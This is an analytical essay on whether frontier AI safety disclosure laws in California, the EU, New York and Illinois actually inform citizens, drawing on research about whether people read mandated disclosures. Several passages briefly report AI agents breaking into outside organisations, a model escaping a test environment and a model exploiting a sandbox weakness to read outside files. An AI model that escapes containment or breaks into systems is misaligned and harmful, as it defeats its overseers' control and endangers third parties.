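# Whether mandated public disclosure of frontier AI safety information informs citizens

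## What the laws make AI developers publish, and what it means to inform a citizen

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to publish information, or to hand it over, so that others can judge or decide better. Nutrition labels and share prospectuses are familiar examples. Since 2025, lawmakers and regulators in California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have imposed such duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies must document how they manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, and must publish some of what they document. Supporters expect the public to learn something from this, while sceptics doubt that anyone outside a small professional circle will read it. It is hard to assess either view without knowing what a company has to publish, who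 receives the rest, and what it would take for a citizen to count as informed.

Lawmakers call these models frontier models. They are general-purpose systems, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and only a few companies can afford the computing power to train one. Legislators use computing power as the measure largely because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

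A frontier AI framework is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risk, covering how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A transparency report accompanies the release of a particular model. Developers often meet the duty to publish one with a system card, their own long account of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Many developers published system cards before any law required them to. In Europe, a developer may also write a Model Report, a full risk assessment for the regulator, and the public may see a summary of it.

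### California

The most detailed publication duties are in *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

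Nearly every duty in the statute depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up across millions of separate conversations, such as biased advice or damage to users' mental health, so these documents are the wrong place to look for the everyday risks of a chatbot.

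SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies past those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, its response to safety incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally, among them the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and a company that uses no outside assessors could apparently satisfy the text by describing that approach.

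Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A company may include all this in a system card. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a company doesn't have to publish a report for a model, however capable, that only its own staff use.

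Developers may redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The statute does not require them to give the full text to an official during that time. The main safeguard against a misleading document is therefore a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

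A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the biggest companies. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the seven facts, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Critics fault SB 53 for lacking any routine check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this criticism. An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted version does not. SB 53 does protect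 employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or superiors in the company, but not to journalists.

Developers must also make confidential reports to government. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

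The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A cyberattack by a model that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if it fits that last description.

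California's public records law does not cover the incident reports, the internal-use summaries or the whistleblower reports. Legislators explained in SB 53 that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report will probably become public, as reports to legislatures tend to do, but the statute does not separately require its publication, and readers will not learn from it which company's model was involved in an incident. The attorney general must produce a similar annual report on whistleblower complaints from the same date.

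### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The main additions give officials more information, through a state register of large frontier developers, and give it to them sooner, by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

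Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, includes the independent audits that California dropped. Large frontier developers must undergo them every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), this is the first such requirement in any American state. An audit could matter more to a citizen than another published policy, because someone other than the developer would have checked the company's claims.

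### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. High-impact capabilities are one ground for classifying a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. It sets no revenue threshold.

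Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models are risky. They must write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, although some openly licensed models are exempt from these two duties. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish what the European Commission's *Article 53* page calls "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". That summary is the only thing the two articles require a developer to make public. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents it chiefly as a way to help rightsholders judge whether a developer respected the legal conditions for mining their texts and data, so citizens worried about safety are not its main audience.

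Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The article does not require them to publish any of this. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign as one way to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which requires companies to document considerably more than SB 53 does.

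Most of that writing goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A signatory gives the Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Under Measure 7.7, it also gives the Office the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report at once.

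The Model Report contains every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. It also includes the known limitations of the safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company must generally update the report for its most capable models every six months.

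Incident reports also go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Commitment 9 gives a signatory two days from learning of its model's involvement to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The European list is wider than California's, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even when nobody is hurt. But the chapter by Samwald and colleagues doesn't provide for a public version of these reports or for anything like California's yearly digest.

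Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Under this condition, informing the public is not in itself a ground for publication, and the company decides in the first instance whether the condition is met. Signatories may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. They need not publish a summarised Model Report for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's safety criteria.

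### Where European enforcement stands

The AI Office's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from the providers' side, Mätzler notes that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests to journalists but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

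The first real test concerns incidents. After AI agents broke into outside organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. It soon ran into two uncertainties in the law. First, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* observes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Second, it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Code suggests that it does, since Commitment 9 applies along "the entire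 model lifecycle", but the Code is voluntary and cannot settle what the Act covers.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify it. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal probes could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European system is therefore producing information, some of it probably very revealing,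 but for now that information goes to officials.

### Who receives what

The table lists the main items under SB 53, the AI Act and the safety chapter of the Code. "As published" means the item is public, so officials can read it too.

| Item | Public | Government | Nobody outside the company | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: frontier AI framework | Yes | As published | – | Standing document; yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
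| California: basic facts in the transparency report | Yes | As published | – | At or before deployment |
| California: summaries of risk assessments and results | Yes | As published | Full assessments | At or before deployment |
| California: redacted passages | Only a description of what is missing and why | No duty to send them | Yes | Company keeps them for five years |
| California: internal-use risk summaries | No | Office of Emergency Services | Full assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets and notifies in writing |
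| California: critical safety incident reports | No | Office of Emergency Services | – | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California: aggregated incident report | No duty to publish | Legislature and Governor | – | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| California: aggregated whistleblower report | No duty to publish | Legislature and Governor | – | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| EU: summary of training content | Yes | As published | – | By the time the model goes on the market |
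| EU: technical documentation and records of key risk decisions | No | Only on request | Until officials ask | Company keeps them up to date |
| EU: full framework | No | AI Office | – | Within five business days of approval |
| EU: full Model Report | No | AI Office | – | By market release, or up to 15 business days later |
| EU: summarised framework and Model Report | Only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | As published | – | No deadline in Measure 10.2 |
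| EU: serious incident reports | No | AI Office and national authorities | – | Two to 15 days for the first report |

Of the 14 items, four routinely go to the public, and a fifth does if a condition is met. Seven go to officials. The other two stay inside the company unless someone with the power to request them does so. This count is crude because it gives a list of supported languages the same weight as a Model Report, but weighting the items by substance would increase the officials' share. In Europe, officials receive the test results with samples, while the public may receive a high-level description.

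What developers must publish is mostly about their plans and the tests they ran before release. Reports of what went wrong afterwards, and of what companies do with their models internally, go to government. A Californian can therefore read how a developer intends to respond to a safety incident but may not hear that one has occurred. Companies can publish more than the law requires. Europeans can also read the frameworks that California makes developers post online, so they benefit from that duty despite what Measure 10.2 leaves out.

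Confidentiality is not necessarily a flaw in these laws. A precise account of how a model bypassed its safeguards could help an attacker, and an official with the full file may protect people better than many readers of a summary could. But the confidential parts of these laws can contribute directly only to protecting citizens, not to informing them.

### What lawmakers said publication would do

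California's lawmakers promised to inform the public. SB 53 drew on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by a working group of academics and policy experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing a stricter bill. The report found the industry opaque in important respects and argued that transparency would help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions, as part of an approach it called "trust but verify". Legislators adopted much of this reasoning in the findings that open SB 53. They declared that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", that the law should alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and that mandatory, standardised reporting is needed to give both "timely and accurate information". The European aims for frontier safety are more modest, as the wording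 of Measure 10.2 suggests. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) speaks of helping people "make informed choices" in connection with a different set of rules that began on the same day, which require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and deepfakes to carry labels.

The Californian findings conflate several things, including public trust, that can occur separately. Reading a reassuring document may increase a person's trust in a company without adding to their knowledge, and learning something true and alarming may reduce that trust. A standard for judging whether the laws inform citizens must therefore refer to what people know and can do.

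### Four tests of being informed

The first test is whether some of the information reaches citizens. Publishing a document on a company's website doesn't guarantee this, because almost nobody may read it or hear about it. But citizens don't have to read the document themselves. Someone who hears on the evening news that a developer found its new model could assist with cyberattacks has received part of a transparency report without opening it.

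Next, the citizen has to understand what the statement means and roughly how much it matters, without needing to follow the statistics. This is hard in the Californian system because each company defines its own thresholds. Two developers can each report that a model stayed below a danger threshold and mean quite different things, and a reader who does not know this has misunderstood both reports.

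Then the person's beliefs have to become more accurate. Testing this means comparing what someone believed before and after the disclosure with the best available account of the facts. This test distinguishes informing people from reassuring or frightening them. The truth of the documents also matters, because people can read and understand a clear report that omits the main danger and end up with less accurate beliefs than they had before.

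Finally, citizens must be able to use the information in a choice, a vote or a complaint. They might be choosing between two chatbots, or deciding whether to give an AI agent access to their email. For such choices, timing and comparability matter as much as content. A report published on a model's release day can guide a decision about that model, unlike an anonymised total in the following year's digest. Voters have more time and can use much less detailed information, provided it bears on something the candidates disagree about.

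Someone who passes all four tests counts as informed. The results are still worth recording separately because different failures need different remedies, such as better distribution for documents that nobody receives and better writing for documents that people misread.

Complaints are the one use that the laws themselves partly provide for. In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services through the same mechanism that developers use. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event meets the legal definition, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, which an outsider would seldom know. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

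Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the AI Act can use the EU's Complaint Tool. According to guidance from Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, complainants can write in any official EU language and need no professional connection to the company. The complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that also made the underlying model. The European Commission has set up a dedicated channel for companies that build products on AI models to report infringements by the model providers.

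## The case that citizens will not read or use the disclosures

American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure laws rarely inform the people they are meant to help. They were writing about loans, surgery and sales contracts, not AI. Their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, begins by calling mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law" (quoted in Ben-Shahar 2014). If they are right, most citizens will fail the first test of being informed, and the quality of the documents will make little difference to them.

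Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to laws that require one party to give another a standard set of facts in the hope that the recipient will choose better, though they accept that information can help people decide. They searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred such laws, covering pawnbrokers, dog breeders, vocational schools, car-towing companies and others. They also surveyed the research on whether these laws work, and found that nutrition labels had been relatively successful but almost all other disclosures had failed.

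They attribute the failures to the number of things that have to go right. They don't estimate the probability of each step, but if six independent steps each had an 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

### What has to go right

Lawmakers have to pick a problem that disclosure can solve, choose the right facts and describe the duty clearly. Asking people which facts they need doesn't help much, because they ask for nearly everything. In one large study, 76% of patients said they would want to hear of any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. A long list puts most readers off, but shortening it may leave out what matters to a particular reader. The duty is also hard to word. If it is vague, cautious companies disclose everything they can think of, and writing a precise one takes more foresight than most lawmakers have.

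The disclosers then have to gather the facts and present them usefully. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main example is the Clery Act, which makes American colleges publish campus crime statistics. The counting rules confuse the officers who apply them, since an aggravated assault on five people counts as five crimes and a robbery of five people counts as one. Colleges report totals rather than rates, so large campuses look worse than small ones. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes also looks more dangerous than one that does neither.

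Less scrupulous disclosers can use flattering language and still technically comply with the law. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might influence doctors for the worse.

Even a good disclosure helps only if its reader knows it exists, finds the relevant part, understands it and makes a better decision as a result. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that facts can replace experience, because an expert recognises familiar patterns where a novice has to weigh each fact separately. People also overrate what they know. In a study of college students who said they knew their Miranda rights, which American police must read to suspects, 95.6% wrongly believed that any confession would end their right to a lawyer. Many people would also rather leave decisions to someone else. Patients in another study scored 80 out of 100 on their wish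 for information but only 33 on their wish to make their own medical decisions.

Citizens have to cope with all the disclosures that lawmakers consider one at a time, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. They illustrate it with an imaginary Chris Consumer, who reads every notice he comes across in a day, from the sticker on his toaster's cord to the terms of an airline's website, and gets to his evening football game midway through the third quarter.

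Improving a single document does little about the number of disclosures people receive. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in experiments. Actual borrowers still receive at least 50 forms, and no single agency has the authority to reduce that number. The paper compares public attention to an overgrazed common, where each lawmaker uses a little and nobody tracks the total.

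### Why legislators keep choosing disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the popularity of disclosure laws to politics. A story about a swindled borrower or a patient who died puts pressure on legislators to act. Disclosure lets them respond without setting prices, banning products or spending much public money, and it appeals both to people who trust markets and to people who want to strengthen individual choice. Companies seldom resist it, because they prefer disclosure to harsher rules. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 passed the US Senate by 92 votes to none. Disclosure laws can also remain in favor even when they fail, because their supporters can always conclude that the notice needed better wording or another item.

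Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that disclosure can displace better protection because legislators come to regard the problem as solved. The history of California's SB 53 partly fits this warning, since its predecessor was vetoed and audits were abandoned. But Illinois adopted annual audits less than a year after California's law, so disclosure in one state did not stop another from requiring more. The realistic alternative in California may also have been no law at all, in which case disclosure did not displace better protection there.

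### How few people read

The best evidence on whether people read disclosures comes from shoppers who were not completing a researcher's task. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. In an earlier version of the study, cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the median visit to the agreement lasted 29 seconds, long enough to read fewer than 150 words of a text that typically exceeded 2,000.

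Because comparing products online is so easy, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms rather than finding them. This is a problem for SB 53, because its requirement of conspicuous publication only makes the documents easier to find.

The most quoted figures come from an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), reported in *The biggest lie on the Internet*. They invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74% used a "quick join" option to skip the privacy policy. Everyone saw the terms of service, which ran to 4,316 words according to IBTimes UK and would take about 18 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. About 98% missed clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency and required users to hand over their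 first-born child as payment.

The law professor Jeff Sovern points out that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class who believed they were evaluating a site before its launch. They had little to lose and a reason to finish quickly, so the 98% may overstate how careless people are when signing up for something they want. But the software shoppers in the study by Bakos and colleagues were considering real purchases, and hardly any of them opened the terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe a software company that hid a $1,000 offer in its licence agreement. Nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

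McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked how long conscientious people would need. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, or ten minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. From data on web traffic, they estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading one policy for each site would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, with a range of 181 to 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours without explaining the difference.)

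The weakest part of the estimate is the number of sites people visit in a year, which McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate from weekly and monthly counts. Even skimming would take 154 hours a year, based on the roughly six minutes that participants in their online test took to find one simple fact in a policy. On these figures, it is sensible to ignore most privacy policies.

### Why a voter has less reason to read than a buyer

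The economist Anthony Downs applied similar reasoning to politics in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Studying an issue takes the voter's own time and effort, but one vote almost never changes the result. The expected benefit of studying is roughly the chance that a single vote decides the election, times the chance that studying moves that vote to the better candidate, times what the better result is worth to the voter. Not studying can therefore be a reasonable choice even for someone who cares who wins, which economists call rational ignorance.

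Suppose that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a statewide election, that studying AI policy has a one in ten chance of correcting the vote, and that the better result is worth $10,000 to the voter. The expected benefit of studying is then a hundredth of a cent. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure at $4.48 an hour in 2008, so even a minute of reading would use leisure worth several hundred times that benefit.

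Studying is worth more to voters who care about other people. If the better result is worth $100 to each of 40 million residents, studying is worth about $40 by the same arithmetic, enough to justify several hours of reading. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that rational ignorance depends on voters being fairly self-interested. Studying AI also cannot correct anyone's vote if both candidates hold the same view of it or neither has one. Downs also recognised that people pick up a good deal of political information from conversation or the news without seeking it out, so voters who never study an issue may still know something about it.

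Buyers can benefit from reading a disclosure because their choice determines what they get. Someone who finds a bad clause in a software licence can avoid it by choosing another product. Users of AI are buyers too, but this gives them little reason to read the documents that SB 53 requires, which deal with catastrophic risk. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims will not be limited to that company's customers. A person who reads two transparency reports and subscribes to the safer chatbot therefore gains almost no protection from the other one. Citizens have less to gain from reading these documents than the software shoppers had from reading a licence, and nearly all of those shoppers chose not to read one.

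### How long the AI documents take to read

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is about 210 pages and roughly 60,000 words long, some 24 times the length of the median privacy policy in McDonald and Cranor's sample. An adult reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would need a little over four hours to finish it, and the technical vocabulary would slow most people down.

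The table's figures for three earlier Anthropic cards are estimates based on their page counts and the September card's average of about 286 words a page. The page counts come from dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5 card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

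| System card | Published | Pages | Approximate reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | about 210 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Anthropic published at least nine such cards between February and November 2026. They covered Opus 4.6 in February; Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April; Opus 4.8 in May; Fable 5 with Mythos 5, and Sonnet 5, in June; Opus 5 in July; Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 in September; and Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 in November. Reading all nine would take nearly 40 hours, a full working week, if the cards not in the table were about as long as September's.

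Tripling the figure to cover OpenAI and Google as well would give about 120 hours. This is a rough guess, because the companies differ in how often they release models and how much they write about each. It also leaves out the frameworks and separate risk reports that the cards refer to.

Even specialists skip parts of the cards. Mowshowitz, who reviews each new card at length, admitted to skipping various things in the 319-page one. By November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he said he now focused on what was new because he had covered so many cards.

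But a citizen does not need to read every page. The September card opens with a four-page summary of around 1,300 words, which takes five or six minutes to read. It includes news that would interest many people, such as Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents. The full assessment under the company's catastrophic risk policy fills 31 pages and takes less than 40 minutes to read.

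The summary is still difficult for an outsider to understand. One sentence reports that a "helpful-only variant" scored within the range for a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", and that Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. A newcomer could read this in ten seconds and learn nothing. The reading-time method therefore overstates the hours a citizen would need and does not show whether those hours would be enough.

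AI has made long documents easier to read since Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz advised confused readers to put their questions to a chatbot. Anyone can now get a plain-language explanation of a 200-page document in seconds, although the chatbot may well be the product the document describes. This removes much of the effort of reading for people who are already curious, but it does little for the many who have never heard of system cards or have no reason to ask about them.

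### Replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider

Reviewers of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book mostly accepted that people do not read disclosures, but disagreed about what follows from that. In *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a seven-part series in the online journal The Regulatory Review, one contributor accused the pair of ignoring disclosures that work, such as fuel economy estimates for cars, company accounts and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Energy Star is a weak example because manufacturers choose whether to take part. The other two are mandatory, and they do suggest that "failure" is too sweeping a verdict. But a fuel economy figure is a single comparable number, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that simple information can work, citing the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. No frontier AI law requires a safety disclosure that simple.

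The same contributor makes two points that matter more for AI. The first is that a duty to report can make a company examine itself, even if no outsider reads the report. A developer that has to publish a summary of its risk assessment may carry out the assessment more carefully, which would make citizens safer without informing them.

The contributor also objects that the book mixes government mandates with terms that companies' own lawyers wrote, such as Apple's long iTunes agreement. The same objection applies to the studies of NameDrop and software licences, which measured attention to private fine print, whereas a mandate could require a better format. The studies are therefore poor evidence against mandates in general, but they are still good evidence about long documents that a company writes in its own way and posts on a website, which is what SB 53 produces.

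In *Less Than I Wanted To Know* (2014), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued against Ben-Shahar and Schneider using their own evidence that people don't read disclosures. She observed that many mandates exist because of what companies do when they are free to write their own fine print. Customers who ignore a mandated notice will also ignore a harmful contract, and she asked whether Ben-Shahar and Schneider would leave those customers to fend for themselves. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review argued that unread disclosure is a symptom of weak regulation, and that the law should limit what contract clauses can do because a company that makes thousands of sales can justify perfecting every clause, while it is never practical for a customer to study them all.

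Radin's question has a fairly clear answer for AI. Without SB 53, each developer would decide whether to publish a system card and what to leave out. The law's minimum content requirements and its ban on misleading statements have some value even if no citizen reads the documents, because the attorney general can enforce them.

### How much of the argument applies to AI

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about lawmakers and disclosers apply strongly here. SB 53 is at the vague end of their range because it lets each company set its own danger thresholds. The Clery Act's perverse incentive also has a close parallel in AI disclosure. Anthropic's September card reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. A developer that invites fewer testers will have fewer such episodes to report, and a reader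 comparing its documents with Anthropic's could easily conclude that the less careful company is safer.

Readers also face overload, but the law is not its main cause. About 67 pages of the September card, nearly a third, cover the model's general abilities and possible welfare, and SB 53 does not require a developer to discuss either at such length. Repealing the law would not necessarily shorten the card. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandates keep growing as legislators respond to each new scandal. This may yet prove true for AI, but so far New York and Illinois have mainly added duties towards officials and auditors.

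The accumulation problem is different for AI disclosures. A borrower has to sign the 50 mortgage forms and a shopper has to click past the licence to get the software, but anyone can use a chatbot without clicking past a transparency report. People who don't want the AI documents therefore lose almost no time to them, which weakens the claim that disclosure harms citizens by distracting them. For the same reason, most people will never come across the documents.

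Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of motives needs some adjustment for AI, because they have in mind people who face an unpleasant decision and want to get it over with. They grant that people happily gather information they enjoy, such as sports results and gossip, and many people find the dangers of AI more interesting than the terms of a software licence. These people may follow the subject closely without expecting any practical benefit, a motive that Downs's calculation leaves out. But they are more likely to turn to news and conversation than to a 210-page report.

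The largest difference between mortgage and AI disclosures is their audience. A mortgage form is for the borrower, so it has failed if the borrower ignores it. The frameworks and transparency reports that California requires are open to everyone, including journalists, academics and rival companies. If only one or two citizens in 1,000 ever open them, publication will have failed to inform the public directly, but the law may still achieve something through those few readers.

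## The case that a few expert readers are enough

A disclosure law can protect people who never read the documents. Most savers don't read company accounts, but the people who do set the prices at which everyone else buys shares. Supporters of AI disclosure can therefore accept nearly everything Ben-Shahar and Schneider found about readers and still defend publication, as long as some competent people read the documents and act on them.

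Disclosure could benefit even people who don't read it. Well-informed customers may force a company to treat all its customers better. Specialists may watch the company and raise an alarm when something goes wrong, so the public needs to pay attention only then. A company may also behave better simply because it has to publish an account of its conduct. These mechanisms depend on very different numbers of readers and fail for different reasons.

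### Careful buyers and everyone else

Economists use "informed minority" to mean the few customers who compare terms before buying. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) is the classic legal treatment of the idea. Schwartz and Wilde criticised lawmakers for asking whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well, and thought they should ask instead whether firms compete hard enough for the customers who shop around.

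In their example, three firms sell the same product for $2, $3 and $4. A buyer who goes to the $4 firm without comparing prices overpays by $2. But if enough other buyers compare prices, the expensive firms have to match the lowest price or lose business. A buyer who doesn't compare prices then also pays $2, whichever firm they choose.

Careful customers protect careless ones only under certain conditions. Sellers must find it too expensive to tell the two groups apart or to write a separate contract for each. Otherwise they can offer the good terms only to the people who check. The two groups must also want roughly the same things, and the careful group must be large enough for its business to matter to sellers.

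How large the informed group must be is a matter of guesswork. Schwartz and Wilde cite two figures from the American debate over consumer credit, both given without justification. Senator Paul Douglas believed that 10% of borrowers could police the market if they were cost-conscious, while a national commission estimated that between a third and a half needed to know the interest rate.

A simple calculation suggests that no single percentage of readers is enough in every case. Suppose a harsh clause saves a seller $1 for each customer who stays, and every customer who reads it leaves, costing the seller $20 in profit. The clause is profitable unless more than about one customer in 21 reads it. If two in every 1,000 customers read it, roughly the share of software shoppers who opened a licence agreement in the study by Bakos and colleagues, the seller loses $40 and gains $998. Two readers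 would make the clause unprofitable only if each lost customer cost the seller about $500 or more.

Some of an AI developer's customers are worth far more than that. A bank that buys access for thousands of employees can afford to have someone read a system card, and the developer would notice if it left. Large customers can often negotiate their own contracts, and then no one else gets the better terms. Improvements to the model itself may benefit more people, because a developer that makes a model safer to please its biggest clients will probably sell the same model to everyone.

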